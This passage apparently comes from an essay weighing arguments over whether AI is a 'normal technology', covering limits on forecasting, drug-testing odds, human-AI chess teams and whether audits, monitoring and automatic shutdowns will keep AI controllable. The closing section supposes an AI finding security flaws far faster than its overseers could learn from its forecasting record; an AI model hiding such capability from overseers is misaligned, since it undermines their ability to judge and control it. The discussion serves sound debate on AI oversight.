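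The AI Futures Project also argues that early humans did not need the best possible Brier score to survive, so it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had brought people exactly to the limit. This is a good reason to doubt that people are near the ceiling at most difficult tasks. It is less convincing for tasks with a low ceiling, such as noughts and crosses, where people's ability to play perfectly needs no special explanation.

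Reeves may go too far in the other direction, because many skills include some forecasting. Investors, generals and scientists all have to judge which of several options will work, so a low ceiling on prediction would limit part of what AI could do for them. But they can sometimes make up for poor prediction by trying more options. If each of ten possible drugs has an independent 10% chance of working and nobody can tell which are best, a laboratory that tests all ten has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works, compared with 10% if it tests only one. AI could help by making drugs cheaper to design and test, although trials on patients would still take time.

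Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that doesn't depend on forecasting. What matters, they say, is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and people gain power by using tools, including AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true almost by definition, because it credits people with every improvement in AI. In chess, teams of people and programs once beat programs playing alone, but the essay estimates that the human partner was useless by about 2013.

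One way to test whether professional forecasters improve an AI system's probabilities is to remove them and see whether the Brier score gets worse. If they only pass on the system's answers, the score will stay the same, and they may be unable to tell when the system is wrong.

That distinction matters for the conclusion that AI will be easier to control. The methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose, such as audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns, would work better if AI had no great advantage over the people using them. But equal accuracy at forecasting elections would not show that AI lacks such an advantage. A security flaw already exists before anyone finds it, so an AI system might find flaws much faster than people while predicting elections no better than they do. Its overseers would then need to know how well it could break into computers, which they could not learn from its forecasting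 record.
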